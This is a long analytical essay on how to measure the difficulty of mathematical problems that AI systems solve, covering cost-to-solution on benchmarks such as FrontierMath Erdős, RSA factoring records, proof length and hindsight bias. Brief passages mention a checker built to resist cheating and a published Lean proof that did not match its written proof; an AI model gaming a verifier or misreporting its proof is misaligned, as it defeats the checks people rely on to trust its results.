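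| Model | Conjectures solved | Average cost of a successful run | Estimated expected cost to solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 | $148 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 | $186 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 | $127 |

Of the three, Claude Opus 4.8 has the most expensive successful runs but the lowest expected cost. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus also spent roughly $10 per solved conjecture on the same list, by its developers' estimate, but it solved only 44 of the 492 conjectures, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147.

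### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős allows the same calculation for problems that mathematicians care about. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest, and required that each solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

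A model solves a conjecture by proving or disproving it in Lean. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures, and an AI system wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. A program called Comparator, built to resist cheating, accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the given statement and adds no assumptions. The models worked without human help or internet access, but they had Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

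GPT-6 Astra disproved conjecture #74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved #126 for $247 in 16 hours. It solved none of the other 66 within the budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none at all. Astra's expected cost to solution was therefore

(66 × $300 + $218 + $247) / 2 ≈ $10,000.

That is over 40 times the average cost of its two successful runs. The figure is very uncertain, though, because two successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%, which would put the expected cost between about $3,000 and $80,000.

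The $300 limit also did not work as planned. Astra was not yet on sale, so the test software priced its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, but Astra's actual prices turned out to be about twice as high. Adamczewski and Bloom found that each failed attempt had cost $545–572. They recalculated every cost and did not count a disproof of conjecture #1, which had cost $405. At Astra's actual prices, the run cost about $37,000 and solved three conjectures, or about $12,000 each, so the mistake makes little difference to the expected cost.

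Epoch then ran Astra on the conjectures again, less systematically and with larger budgets. In the table below, the expected costs for the last three conjectures are based on an assumed $550 per failed attempt, about the same as in the benchmark run. These estimates are probably too low, because the larger budgets allowed later attempts to cost more.

| Conjecture | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Expected cost to solution |
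|---|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | Colouring infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | $159 |
| #126 | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | $211 |
| #1 | Sets whose subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | About $1,400 |
| #548 | Trees inside larger graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 | About $1,500 |
| #571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given graph | 1 of 3 | $617 | About $1,700 |

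These results are good evidence that #74 and #126 were easier for Astra than the other three, but they aren't enough to rank the other three. If every dollar has the same chance of producing a solution, one success from about $1,500 of spending is consistent with an expected cost anywhere from $260 to $58,000.

All the attempts cost over $220,000 and solved five conjectures, or about $44,000 per solution. Dividing by the 14 successful attempts instead gives about $16,000, but most of those attempts only solved #74 or #126 again. The $44,000 is four times the benchmark figure because the first round had already solved the easiest conjectures, and most of the later money went to conjectures that Astra never solved. Neither figure measures the difficulty of a typical conjecture on the list, because both are averages over very unequal problems and depend on how long Epoch kept paying for attempts.

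### What 172 failures show

Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. If every attempt had the same chance of success *p*, the chance of 172 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)¹⁷². This falls below 5% once *p* is above about 1.7%, so 1.7% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt.

The bound is weaker than it looks because the conjectures are not equally hard. Suppose three of the 56 had a 20% chance of success per attempt and the rest had none. With three attempts on each, there would be a 13% chance that all nine attempts on the easier three failed, so a complete lack of successes would not be surprising. For a single conjecture with three failed attempts, the calculation behind the bound gives an upper limit of 63%. Epoch's data therefore rule out a high average success rate but barely constrain the rate for any particular conjecture.

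The attempts are not fully independent either. A model may make the same mistake every time it tries a problem, and some of the conjectures are related. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums. Adamczewski and Bloom say one new insight might settle all seven, although that would surprise them.

The set of 56 is also a selected group, because it leaves out every conjecture that Astra solved. If the one successful attempt on #548 had failed, all three attempts on it would have counted as failures and made the bound look slightly tighter.

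By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the conjectures, including at least 12 that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's tests. Many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark.

### What published costs include

AI companies sometimes publish the cost of a result, but they don't all count the same things. An internal version of Astra found OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, and OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per result. The problems settled include Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183 and Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the largest convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it.

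The $2,000 estimate uses GPT-5.6 Sol's prices and would be about $4,000 at the prices Epoch later used for Astra. It seems to cover only the search for the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote Lean proofs afterwards.

OpenAI calls the ten results a selection and does not give the number of problems it tried. If it had spent $200 on each of 20 problems to get ten solutions, the expected cost per solution would be $400. With 1,000 problems, it would be $20,000. The published $200 is close to the $218 and $247 that Astra's two successes cost in the benchmark run. These are the right figures to compare because all three leave out work on other problems. Comparing the $200 with the $10,000 per solution on FrontierMath Erdős would make OpenAI's ten problems look 50 times easier for no good reason.

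Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports much higher costs for two results in cryptography. Finding, developing and verifying an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, took about 60 hours and $100,000. This excludes the working time of the researcher who guided the model, Claude Mythos Preview. An improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, also cost about $100,000. Researchers then spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the attack and preparing the paper.

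| Work | Published cost | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OEIS Open* | $6–10 per solution | Successful runs, with Lean proofs | Failed runs |
| FrontierMath Erdős, benchmark run | About $10,000 per solution | All 68 attempts, with Lean proofs | Selecting and formalizing the conjectures |
| OpenAI's ten results | About $200 per result | Tokens needed to find the solutions | Manuscripts, Lean proofs and any other problems tried |
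| HAWK attack | About $100,000 | Finding, developing and verifying the attack | The researcher's time |
| Attack on weakened AES | About $100,000 | The model's work | Several hundred hours of human checking and writing |

The HAWK attack cost 500 times as much as the average OpenAI result, but it was not necessarily 500 times harder to find. Anthropic used a different model, ran many copies of it together, and also built a working demonstration of the attack. A better-organised search might have found the same attack for much less.

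### Prices, prompts and proof assistants

Even a complete record of spending reflects more than a problem's difficulty, most obviously price. When Astra's prices turned out to be twice as high as expected, the measured cost of every attempt roughly doubled, though the conjectures had not changed. Counting tokens instead of dollars avoids this, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model.

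The instructions given to a model can matter even more. Anthropic's first runs on AES ended with Claude reporting that there was nothing easy left to find. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its set-up to look for new ideas, and found the attack after a few more messages of encouragement. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded only failures.

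Other changes to the set-up make little difference. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski gave models a library of mathematics papers and, separately, a more elaborate agent program that could delegate work to copies of the model, but neither raised the share of conjectures solved. An evaluator can't tell in advance which details will matter, so the computing spent on a solution is only meaningful alongside a full description of how the model worked.

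Formalizing a proof in Lean adds its own cost. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, its proof ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The later Lean version came to 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI, mainly because it relied on a deep result missing from Lean's standard library. The Lean version had to derive that result from first principles instead of citing it, as the written proof could. A model might therefore find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and still exhaust its budget while formalizing it.

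Counting the computing spent on formalizing a proof in the proof assistant Lean makes some problems look harder than they are. Two conjectures may take equal effort to solve on paper, but if one proof uses elementary counting and the other uses advanced geometry, the second can take far more computing to formalize. Epoch AI avoided Lean in FrontierMath: Open Problems partly because it wanted to separate mathematical ability from skill at formalization. It also notes that nobody can predict how hard a proof will be to formalize before knowing what the proof contains. An evaluator could reduce the distortion by recording when a model first writes down a complete argument and counting the computing used for formalization separately. Someone would still have to read the argument to confirm that it was complete.

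For a problem that no run has solved, spending gives only a lower bound on difficulty. The bound is about a third of the total spent, as with the failed months of human work on the M23 problem. Three failed attempts at $550 each come to $1,650, so an observer can be fairly confident that the expected cost of a solution for that model is above $550, but it could be $2,000 or $2 billion.

### Using one frozen model as a yardstick

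A more basic problem is that a measure taken from AI runs cannot by itself show that AI is solving harder problems. Suppose a conjecture costs $10,000 on average to solve with today's model and $100 with next year's. If difficulty is defined as the cost of solving a problem with the current model, the conjecture has become 100 times easier. Similarly, if a developer always spends up to $300 per attempt, the problems its models solve will mostly have costs of a few hundred dollars or less, however much the models improve.

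The best reply is to rank all the problems by their expected cost for one frozen model, with its instructions, tools and prices also fixed. Later models would not affect the ranking. If they solved problems that were more expensive for the frozen model, they would be solving harder problems in at least that sense, even if their own runs cost less. Astra's repeated runs are a small example of such a ranking, with #74 and #126 below the other three solved conjectures.

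A longer ranking would be expensive. It takes about ten successes to estimate a problem's expected cost to within a factor of two. If the expected cost is $10,000, that means spending $100,000. Ranking 68 such problems would cost $6.8 million, and ranking harder problems would cost much more. A cheaper plan is to give each problem a few attempts at several budgets and sort the problems into broad bands.

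The ranking also covers only the problems that the frozen model solved. Astra solved none of the remaining 63 conjectures, so its runs can't rank them or show whether the 12 or more that others had solved by late October were easier than the 51 or so still open. Yet these problems matter most for a claim that AI has moved on to harder ones. Spending more on the frozen model would extend the ranking, but probably slowly, judging by the small gains from extra spending in *OEIS Open*.

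A frozen model also has its own strengths and weaknesses, so its ranking of problems may not apply to other solvers. Ranking the same problems with a second model would show whether the two orders agree. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both solved the same 35 of the *OEIS Open* conjectures, so comparing how much computing each used on them would be an easy first test. A model from a different developer would make a stronger test, because two models from the same company may share strengths and weaknesses.

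The evaluator also needs the frozen model to remain available for years, so a model with downloadable weights is safer than one that a company can withdraw. An old model has an advantage over a new one because its training data cannot contain solutions published later.

### Factoring, where the cost is known in advance

In rare cases, people can estimate how much computing a solution will take before anyone has found it. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered cash prizes for factoring them. Checking an answer takes a single division, but finding one takes so much computing that a common encryption system, also called RSA, relies on that difficulty.

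The fastest published method for numbers of this kind is the number field sieve. Leaving out smaller corrections, the number of steps it needs for a number *N* grows like

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

The size of a number is therefore enough to estimate how hard it is to factor relative to other numbers. *New RSA number factored* estimates from size alone that RSA-260, which has 260 digits, offers 74 bits of security, so factoring it should take about as much work as guessing a 74-bit key. According to Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much work as RSA-250. The formula gives 2.6 times.

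The table below combines the formula with the dates of recent records. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists those up to 2020. The figure in an RSA number's name is sometimes its length in decimal digits and sometimes its length in bits, so RSA-896 is only ten decimal digits longer than RSA-260.

| Number | Factored | Time since the previous record | Predicted cost relative to the previous record |
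|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | December 2019 | 10 years | 2.2 times |
| RSA-250 | February 2020 | 3 months | 2.7 times |
| RSA-260 | September 2026 | 6½ years | 2.6 times |
| RSA-896 | September 2026 | 16 days | 2.6 times |

Each factoring record should have needed two to three times as much computing as the one before, yet the waits between records ranged from 16 days to ten years because the number of people trying varied, as did their machines and software. RSA-260 stayed unfactored for 35 years, but Thomé thought factoring it was "certainly feasible", if not easy. Its age would have been a poorer guide to its difficulty than an estimate of the computing needed, though such an estimate isn't usually available for other problems.

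Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260 on X and gave few details of his method. Weis (2026) published the next record in *RSA-896* and credited Claude's help. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. Factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so roughly 1,100 GPUs were running at once. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says the work used idle GPUs and that RSA-2048, a size in common use, is still out of reach of ordinary computers.

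Factoring RSA-896 therefore took engineering and computing power but no new mathematics. The site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder with the same method, which agrees with the formula above. Because the computing required rises so steeply and is so well understood, factoring RSA-2048 in ten days on a thousand GPUs would show that someone had a better method, even if they kept it secret. Epoch AI gives fast factoring of large numbers as an example of a problem where a program can recognise a likely breakthrough without a proof.

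The formula describes the best published method, so it can only overstate how hard factoring is. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a more efficient way to factor 1024-bit keys, and that larger keys remain secure.

Rumours of a much bigger improvement spread in November 2026. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, citing several sources, said OpenAI or Anthropic may have found a way to factor in polynomial time, meaning that the steps required grow only as a fixed power of the number's length. The article traces the rumour to six AI-generated papers from Google Research, which prove the running time of the number field sieve without unproven assumptions. Such a proof makes the existing scale more reliable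 but doesn't make factoring faster.

With a polynomial-time method, factoring time would grow far more slowly with a number's length. If it grew as the cube of the length, for example, RSA-2048 would take only about 12 times as long as RSA-896. Factoring a particular number is therefore a very different task from finding a faster way to factor. Anyone who uses the known method can predict how much computing a number will take, but finding a faster method is an ordinary open problem, and nobody knows how hard it is.

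### Records without a price list

Records for the rank of elliptic curves also form a numerical scale, but no formula predicts how much computing the next step will take. The step from rank 28 to rank 29 took 18 years, while the step from 30 to 31 took three days. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, so a search for a higher one might take little computing, take an enormous amount, or be hopeless.

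The records also differ in how much effort people had put into beating them. Epoch included the record of 29 because people had seriously tried to beat it. Epoch counts such a problem as solved once the original record is beaten. By default, it doesn't make the new record an official target, because a new record has usually had less attention and the significance of beating it is harder to judge. The record of 30 was beaten too quickly for anyone else to have made a serious attempt.

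## Can difficulty be judged from the solution afterwards?

A finished solution provides evidence about a problem's difficulty that was unavailable while the problem was open. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Litt writes that many open problems "can only really be evaluated in retrospect". He would ask whether an AI system did something new or just scaled up existing ideas or computing. Bloom, in the same commentary, also wants to know whether the methods solve other problems or change how mathematicians understand an area. People also notice how long a proof is and how easily others can now find it themselves.

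Three famous problems, all solved in 2026, allow a test of these signs.

### The three solutions

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement gives many more. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, 2026).

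The points of Erdős's grid can be written as complex numbers *a* + *bi* with whole-number *a* and *b*. The model replaced them with points from larger number systems that contain many numbers of length exactly one. Adding any of these numbers to a point moves it by one unit, so each creates many unit distances. The model kept the primes fixed and let the number system grow, whereas Erdős had used more and more primes within one number system. A theorem from the 1960s shows that suitable systems exist. In the simplified version, the number of pairs of points one unit apart is at least *n*^(1+δ), with δ about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin soon raised δ to 0.014, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

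The cycle double cover conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Under the conjecture, some collection of loops covers every line exactly twice, unless removing a single line would disconnect part of the graph. According to Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI published a proof by GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The model was instructed to divide the work among up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Noga Alon of Princeton said the conjecture had received considerable attention and the proof was surprisingly short.

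Under the Riemann hypothesis, all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and Lean code, with no paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the result.

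On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short, readable derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on one person's simplification of the Lean proof and another's exposition. One necessary estimate is still unproved.

### Proof length

The three proofs differ enormously in length, but so do different versions of the same proof.

| Result | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 18 pages, later cut to a few | 14,831 lines, about 33,000 lines or 1.2 million lines |
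| Cycle double cover | Short | 5,713 lines |
| Riemann hypothesis | About 60,000 pages | 17 million lines |

*Beyond the Library* (2026) compares the two shorter Lean versions of the unit distance proof. One is less than half as long as the other, though both assume the same two results from earlier papers. The longest version is about 80 times as long as the shortest. The page count for the Riemann proof is also unreliable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first gave a figure of over 250,000 pages, then called it a joke, and that he bets most of the proof is unnecessary.

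A short proof can be very hard to find. If a proof has ten steps and a mathematician could plausibly choose any of ten moves at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences, and the finished proof shows only one that works. Prominent mathematicians missed the short proof of the cycle double cover conjecture for about 50 years. But a long proof can come from routine work. A proof that checks 10,000 cases in the same way can fill thousands of pages and contain a single idea.

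Experiments with randomly generated statements suggest that most provable statements have proofs that a computer can find quickly. Zenil (2012), in *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs*, collected almost 10,000 results from an automatic theorem prover working on small logic problems. The prover settled most of the problems early, and the number it settled fell quickly over time. He found a similar pattern in tiny computer programs. Of about 2.1 million that eventually stopped, 91% stopped within three steps, and the slowest took 21. But open problems aren't a random sample, because mathematicians have already settled many of the questions with quick proofs. Those that remain may well come from the rare slow cases.

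No general formula gives the maximum length that a statement's shortest proof might have. If one did, a computer could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length. Logicians showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement.

Some theorems have only long proofs from a given set of axioms. One example, based on a trick that goes back to Kurt Gödel, is the statement "this statement has no proof shorter than a million symbols", written in the language of arithmetic. If it had a shorter proof, the axioms would prove something false. So if the axioms prove only truths, it has no such proof and is therefore true. It can still be proved from the axioms by ruling out every shorter candidate proof, but the resulting proof is enormous. The argument in this paragraph is much shorter because it assumes that the axioms prove only truths, which cannot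 be proved from those axioms.

The pigeonhole principle, that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot fit into *n* holes with one pigeon per hole, is a more natural example. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, a simple method behind many automated provers, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n* to prove this. A person who is allowed to count can prove it in a line. The length of the shortest proof therefore depends on the available tools as well as the theorem. Nobody has shown that the Riemann hypothesis needs a long proof from the usual axioms. Holtz's derivation suggests that it may not, although the estimate she leaves out could account for much of a full proof's length.

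### Old techniques and new ones

In July, Bloom wrote that AI's progress in mathematics had so far come from existing techniques, often used in creative ways. He pictures mathematical knowledge as a spiky shape, because specialists have pushed far ahead in narrow directions. Its convex hull is the region enclosed by a rubber sheet stretched over the spikes. An AI system fills a gap inside the hull when it connects results from distant specialities, and extends the hull when it makes advances with a new technique.

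The unit distance disproof applied the growing number systems to Erdős's problem, which nobody had managed before. Number theorists already had these systems, and others had used them to build codes and pack spheres. The cycle double cover proof also combined existing methods, within a field that had long studied the problem.

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof appears, on very early analysis, to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of deep links between number theory and other fields. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. That judgment could change, since Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that "we don't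 even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

Zador, who is not a mathematician, has also tried to measure how widely a proof ranges. He uses software to assign each step to a field and then calculates an effective number of fields. This number is 1 if every step belongs to the same field, and *N* if the steps are spread evenly over *N* fields. This measure could identify a proof that connects many specialities, but it can't show whether any of the steps is new.

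Bloom's distinction describes the kind of progress a solution makes but doesn't measure difficulty. If the Riemann proof turns out to use only known techniques, it will lie inside their hull, yet people found the hypothesis harder to prove than many theorems that needed a new technique. The hull is also not well defined, as Liu (2026) remarks in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. In the unit distance disproof, for example, keeping the primes fixed and varying the number system was a familiar idea to some number theorists but new in plane geometry.

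Mathematicians can more easily check whether a method solves other problems, given time. The unit distance construction has already helped them disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. But Sawin found serious obstacles to using it on two closely related questions, about the number of different distances between points in the plane and about unit distances in three dimensions. Reuse is mostly evidence of notability rather than difficulty, because a simple trick can solve many problems and a solution that took ten years can be useless for anything else.

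### How large a hint would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, one of the nine who wrote about the unit distance disproof, proposes a measure that avoids counting pages. He asks how much information an expert would need in order to reconstruct a proof. Suppose that the shortest sufficient hint is *k* bits long and that the expert then needs time *t*. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^*k* possible hints of that length, so the difficulty is roughly

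2^*k* + *t*.

In an invented example, proof A needs an 8-bit hint and 20 hours of work, while proof B needs a 16-bit hint and 2 hours. If it takes an hour to try and reject each wrong hint, A's difficulty is about 2⁸ + 20 = 276 hours and B's is about 2¹⁶ + 2 = 65,538 hours. B is far harder to find, even though it takes less work once the hint is known.

Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more. The hint "look for a counterexample" is worth one bit to someone who thinks a conjecture is equally likely to be true or false. It is worth −log₂(0.05), or about 4.3 bits, to an expert who thinks the conjecture has only a 5% chance of being false. Most experts believed the unit distance conjecture, and Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove it.

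His impression is that the hints needed for the unit distance disproof are fairly short in total. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related result on distinct distances would have needed many more. He calls this wild speculation, and there is no agreed way to encode hints as bits. A team could still test the measure roughly by giving hints one at a time to specialists who have not seen a proof, until one of them finds it.

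Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time the group spent studying the AI's solution. But the AI's announcement was a large hint, and she adds that without it, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a team or look for a counterexample.

The same problem affects rediscoveries. Liu reports that, days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. This suggests that more than one company's models could find the solution, but the evidence is weaker because anyone setting up such a run after the announcement could know to ask for a disproof. If knowing this provides 4.3 bits of information, it shortens the search by a factor of about 20. Repeated runs that lead to several different proofs are better evidence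 that models could solve a problem, as long as nobody gave them the hint.

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by another route, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Unless Masullo can repair it, the draft isn't evidence that people were close to a proof without AI.

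### Grading significance and autonomy

With a published scale, judges would at least answer the same questions. *Towards autonomous mathematics research* (2026), from the Google DeepMind group that studied 700 Erdős problems, proposes one. It grades a result's significance on five levels, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. It grades autonomy separately, according to whether the work was mainly human, a collaboration or essentially the AI's own. This prevents a minor result that needed no human help from looking like a major one.

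Neither grade is easy to assign. Gowers would have recommended the disproof of the unit distance conjecture to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. Bloom also finds it impressive but expects some geometers to be disappointed, because it offers no powerful new geometric tools. A judge who considers how famous the problem is will grade the result higher than one who considers what the proof teaches. The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about polynomial maps, is also hard to grade. Alpöge and Claude disproved the conjecture in July for three or more dimensions, but Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

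Autonomy is difficult to grade even when everyone agrees on the facts. OpenAI's model produced the unit distance disproof in one attempt, and people then worked with another AI system to improve the writing. Most judges would probably call that autonomous. The Riemann proof came from months of repeated, expert-guided work, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes. Yet Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One judge could call this a collaboration while another calls the last and perhaps hardest part essentially autonomous. Separate grades for choosing the problem, finding the key ideas, filling in the details and checking the result would reduce such disagreements, especially if judges could read the transcripts.

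### Hindsight bias

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. He told some groups that one of the outcomes had happened and did not tell another group how the war ended. People who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the uninformed group did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

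Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate the chances of various events. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened.

Mathematicians also risk underestimating a problem's difficulty once they have read the proof. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture and made no progress. He had thought of letting the number system grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. He now finds nothing in the solution all that surprising, but warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

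Lowering one's estimate of a problem's difficulty after reading the proof is sometimes justified. If a proof uses only known methods, the problem did not need new ones. But a finished proof leaves out the failed approaches, and a reader who forgets them will underestimate the difficulty. Suppose a problem has 50 plausible approaches, each takes a month to test, and only one works. A solver who tries them in random order will need about 25 months on average, but the published solution will look like one month's work.

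Sawin explains why the right approach to the unit distance problem looked unpromising. The natural first step is to replace Erdős's grid with points from some other fixed number system, but this gives exactly the same bound as the grid. That result gives no reason to expect that a growing sequence of systems would do better.

A transcript of an AI system's work can show some of the failed attempts that the finished solution leaves out. Arul Shankar, who read the OpenAI model's reasoning, says it tried a vast array of ideas and abandoned them fairly quickly before it reached the crucial one. Human mathematicians rarely leave such a record.

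Gowers's reaction to the disproof was partly free of hindsight because he first misheard the news. He spent an evening believing that the model had proved the unit distance conjecture. When he learned the next morning that the model had disproved it, he was relieved, because he could more easily imagine an AI system finding a counterexample without deep insight. He had not yet seen the argument, so its apparent simplicity cannot explain why he changed his mind.

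Written predictions are a more dependable protection against hindsight. On 16 April, Bloom put the unit distance problem on his list of top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all of them were trivial. According to Zador, Tao said on a podcast in October that AI still couldn't touch the Riemann hypothesis, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge released the proof five weeks later. Both statements make it harder to claim that everyone knew these problems were easy.

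Researchers could also repeat Fischhoff's experiment with mathematicians, using theorems that their authors have proved but not published. A group of specialists would read each statement, with only half also seeing the proof, and estimate how long an expert would need to find a proof. The difference between the two halves' estimates would show how much reading a proof changes the estimate, and the authors' own working times would roughly indicate which half was closer.

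### Caveats written in advance

None of the three famous problems was in the pilot set of FrontierMath: Open Problems, but applying Epoch AI's advance caveats to them shows how well such caveats work.

The caveat about overlooked earlier results applies only if those results already contained most of the work, not if an AI system adapted known results in a new way. The unit distance disproof relies heavily on earlier number theory, and Wood objects that OpenAI's paper did not properly credit closely related ideas. The disproof probably counts in full because none of the earlier work had solved the geometric problem, but this depends on what a judge means by "most of the work".

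Another caveat covers brute force, which Epoch illustrates with a supercomputer running an optimized search for a month. Zador compares Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis with that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. But a language model that tries one argument after another is not running the conventional search that Epoch described, and neither are the 64 agents that OpenAI's prompt allowed on the cycle double cover conjecture. A revised caveat would need a threshold for how much computing by a language model counts as brute force.

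The caveat about verifiers also applies to Lean proofs. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches the standard statement in Lean's mathematical library. An earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows why such care is necessary. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's announcement did not correspond to its written proof.

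Epoch's list gives no rule for how much to discount a solution with a caveat. An evaluator could set the discount in advance, for example by lowering a result one tier if an overlooked paper contained the main idea. The list also has no general discount for counterexamples, although both Gowers and Bloom were less impressed when they learned that the unit distance result was one. In 1995 Erdős offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof, so under his terms the counterexample earns the full amount.

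## Are the problems that are hard for people also hard for AI?

The time a problem has been open, expert ratings and working hours measure how hard it is for people, while token costs measure how hard it is for an AI model. Anyone who puts these measures on a single scale assumes that the same problems are hard for both. If that assumption is wrong, anyone who claims that AI is solving harder problems needs to specify whether they are harder for people or for AI.

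### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A low exam score can mean a weak student or a hard exam. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, deals with this by estimating the ability of the solvers and the difficulty of the problems at the same time. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each solver an ability θ and each problem a difficulty *b*:

P(solved) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))).

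A solver whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success are exp(θ) divided by exp(*b*), or *A*/*D* if we write *A* for exp(θ) and *D* for exp(*b*). Here is an invented example with three solvers.

| Solver | Success rate on Problem 1 | Success rate on Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 20% |
| Y | 80% | 50% |
| Z | 94% | Not tried |

Only ratios matter, so we can set X's *A* to 1. X has even odds on Problem 1, which gives that problem a *D* of 1, and odds of 1 to 4 on Problem 2, which gives it a *D* of 4. Y's odds of 4 to 1 on Problem 1 and 1 to 1 on Problem 2 both imply an *A* of 4. Z's odds on Problem 1 are about 16 to 1, so Z's *A* is about 16. The formula then predicts that Z will have odds of about 16 to 4, or an 80% chance, on Problem 2, which Z has never tried.

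*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to compare AI models that had taken different tests. It treated each benchmark as one large problem and added a slope to the formula, because some benchmarks vary more in question difficulty than others. The data included 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to newer data. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' overlapping results. Nguyen and Fithian count METR's time horizons as another application of item response theory.

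The method cannot give a finite difficulty to a problem that nobody has solved. Suppose X, Y and Z each try Problem 3 once and fail. The chance of three failures would be 38% if the problem's *D* were 16, 88% if it were 160, and 99% if it were 1,600. The estimate is the difficulty that makes the results most probable, and here a higher difficulty always makes the failures more probable, so the best estimate is infinite.

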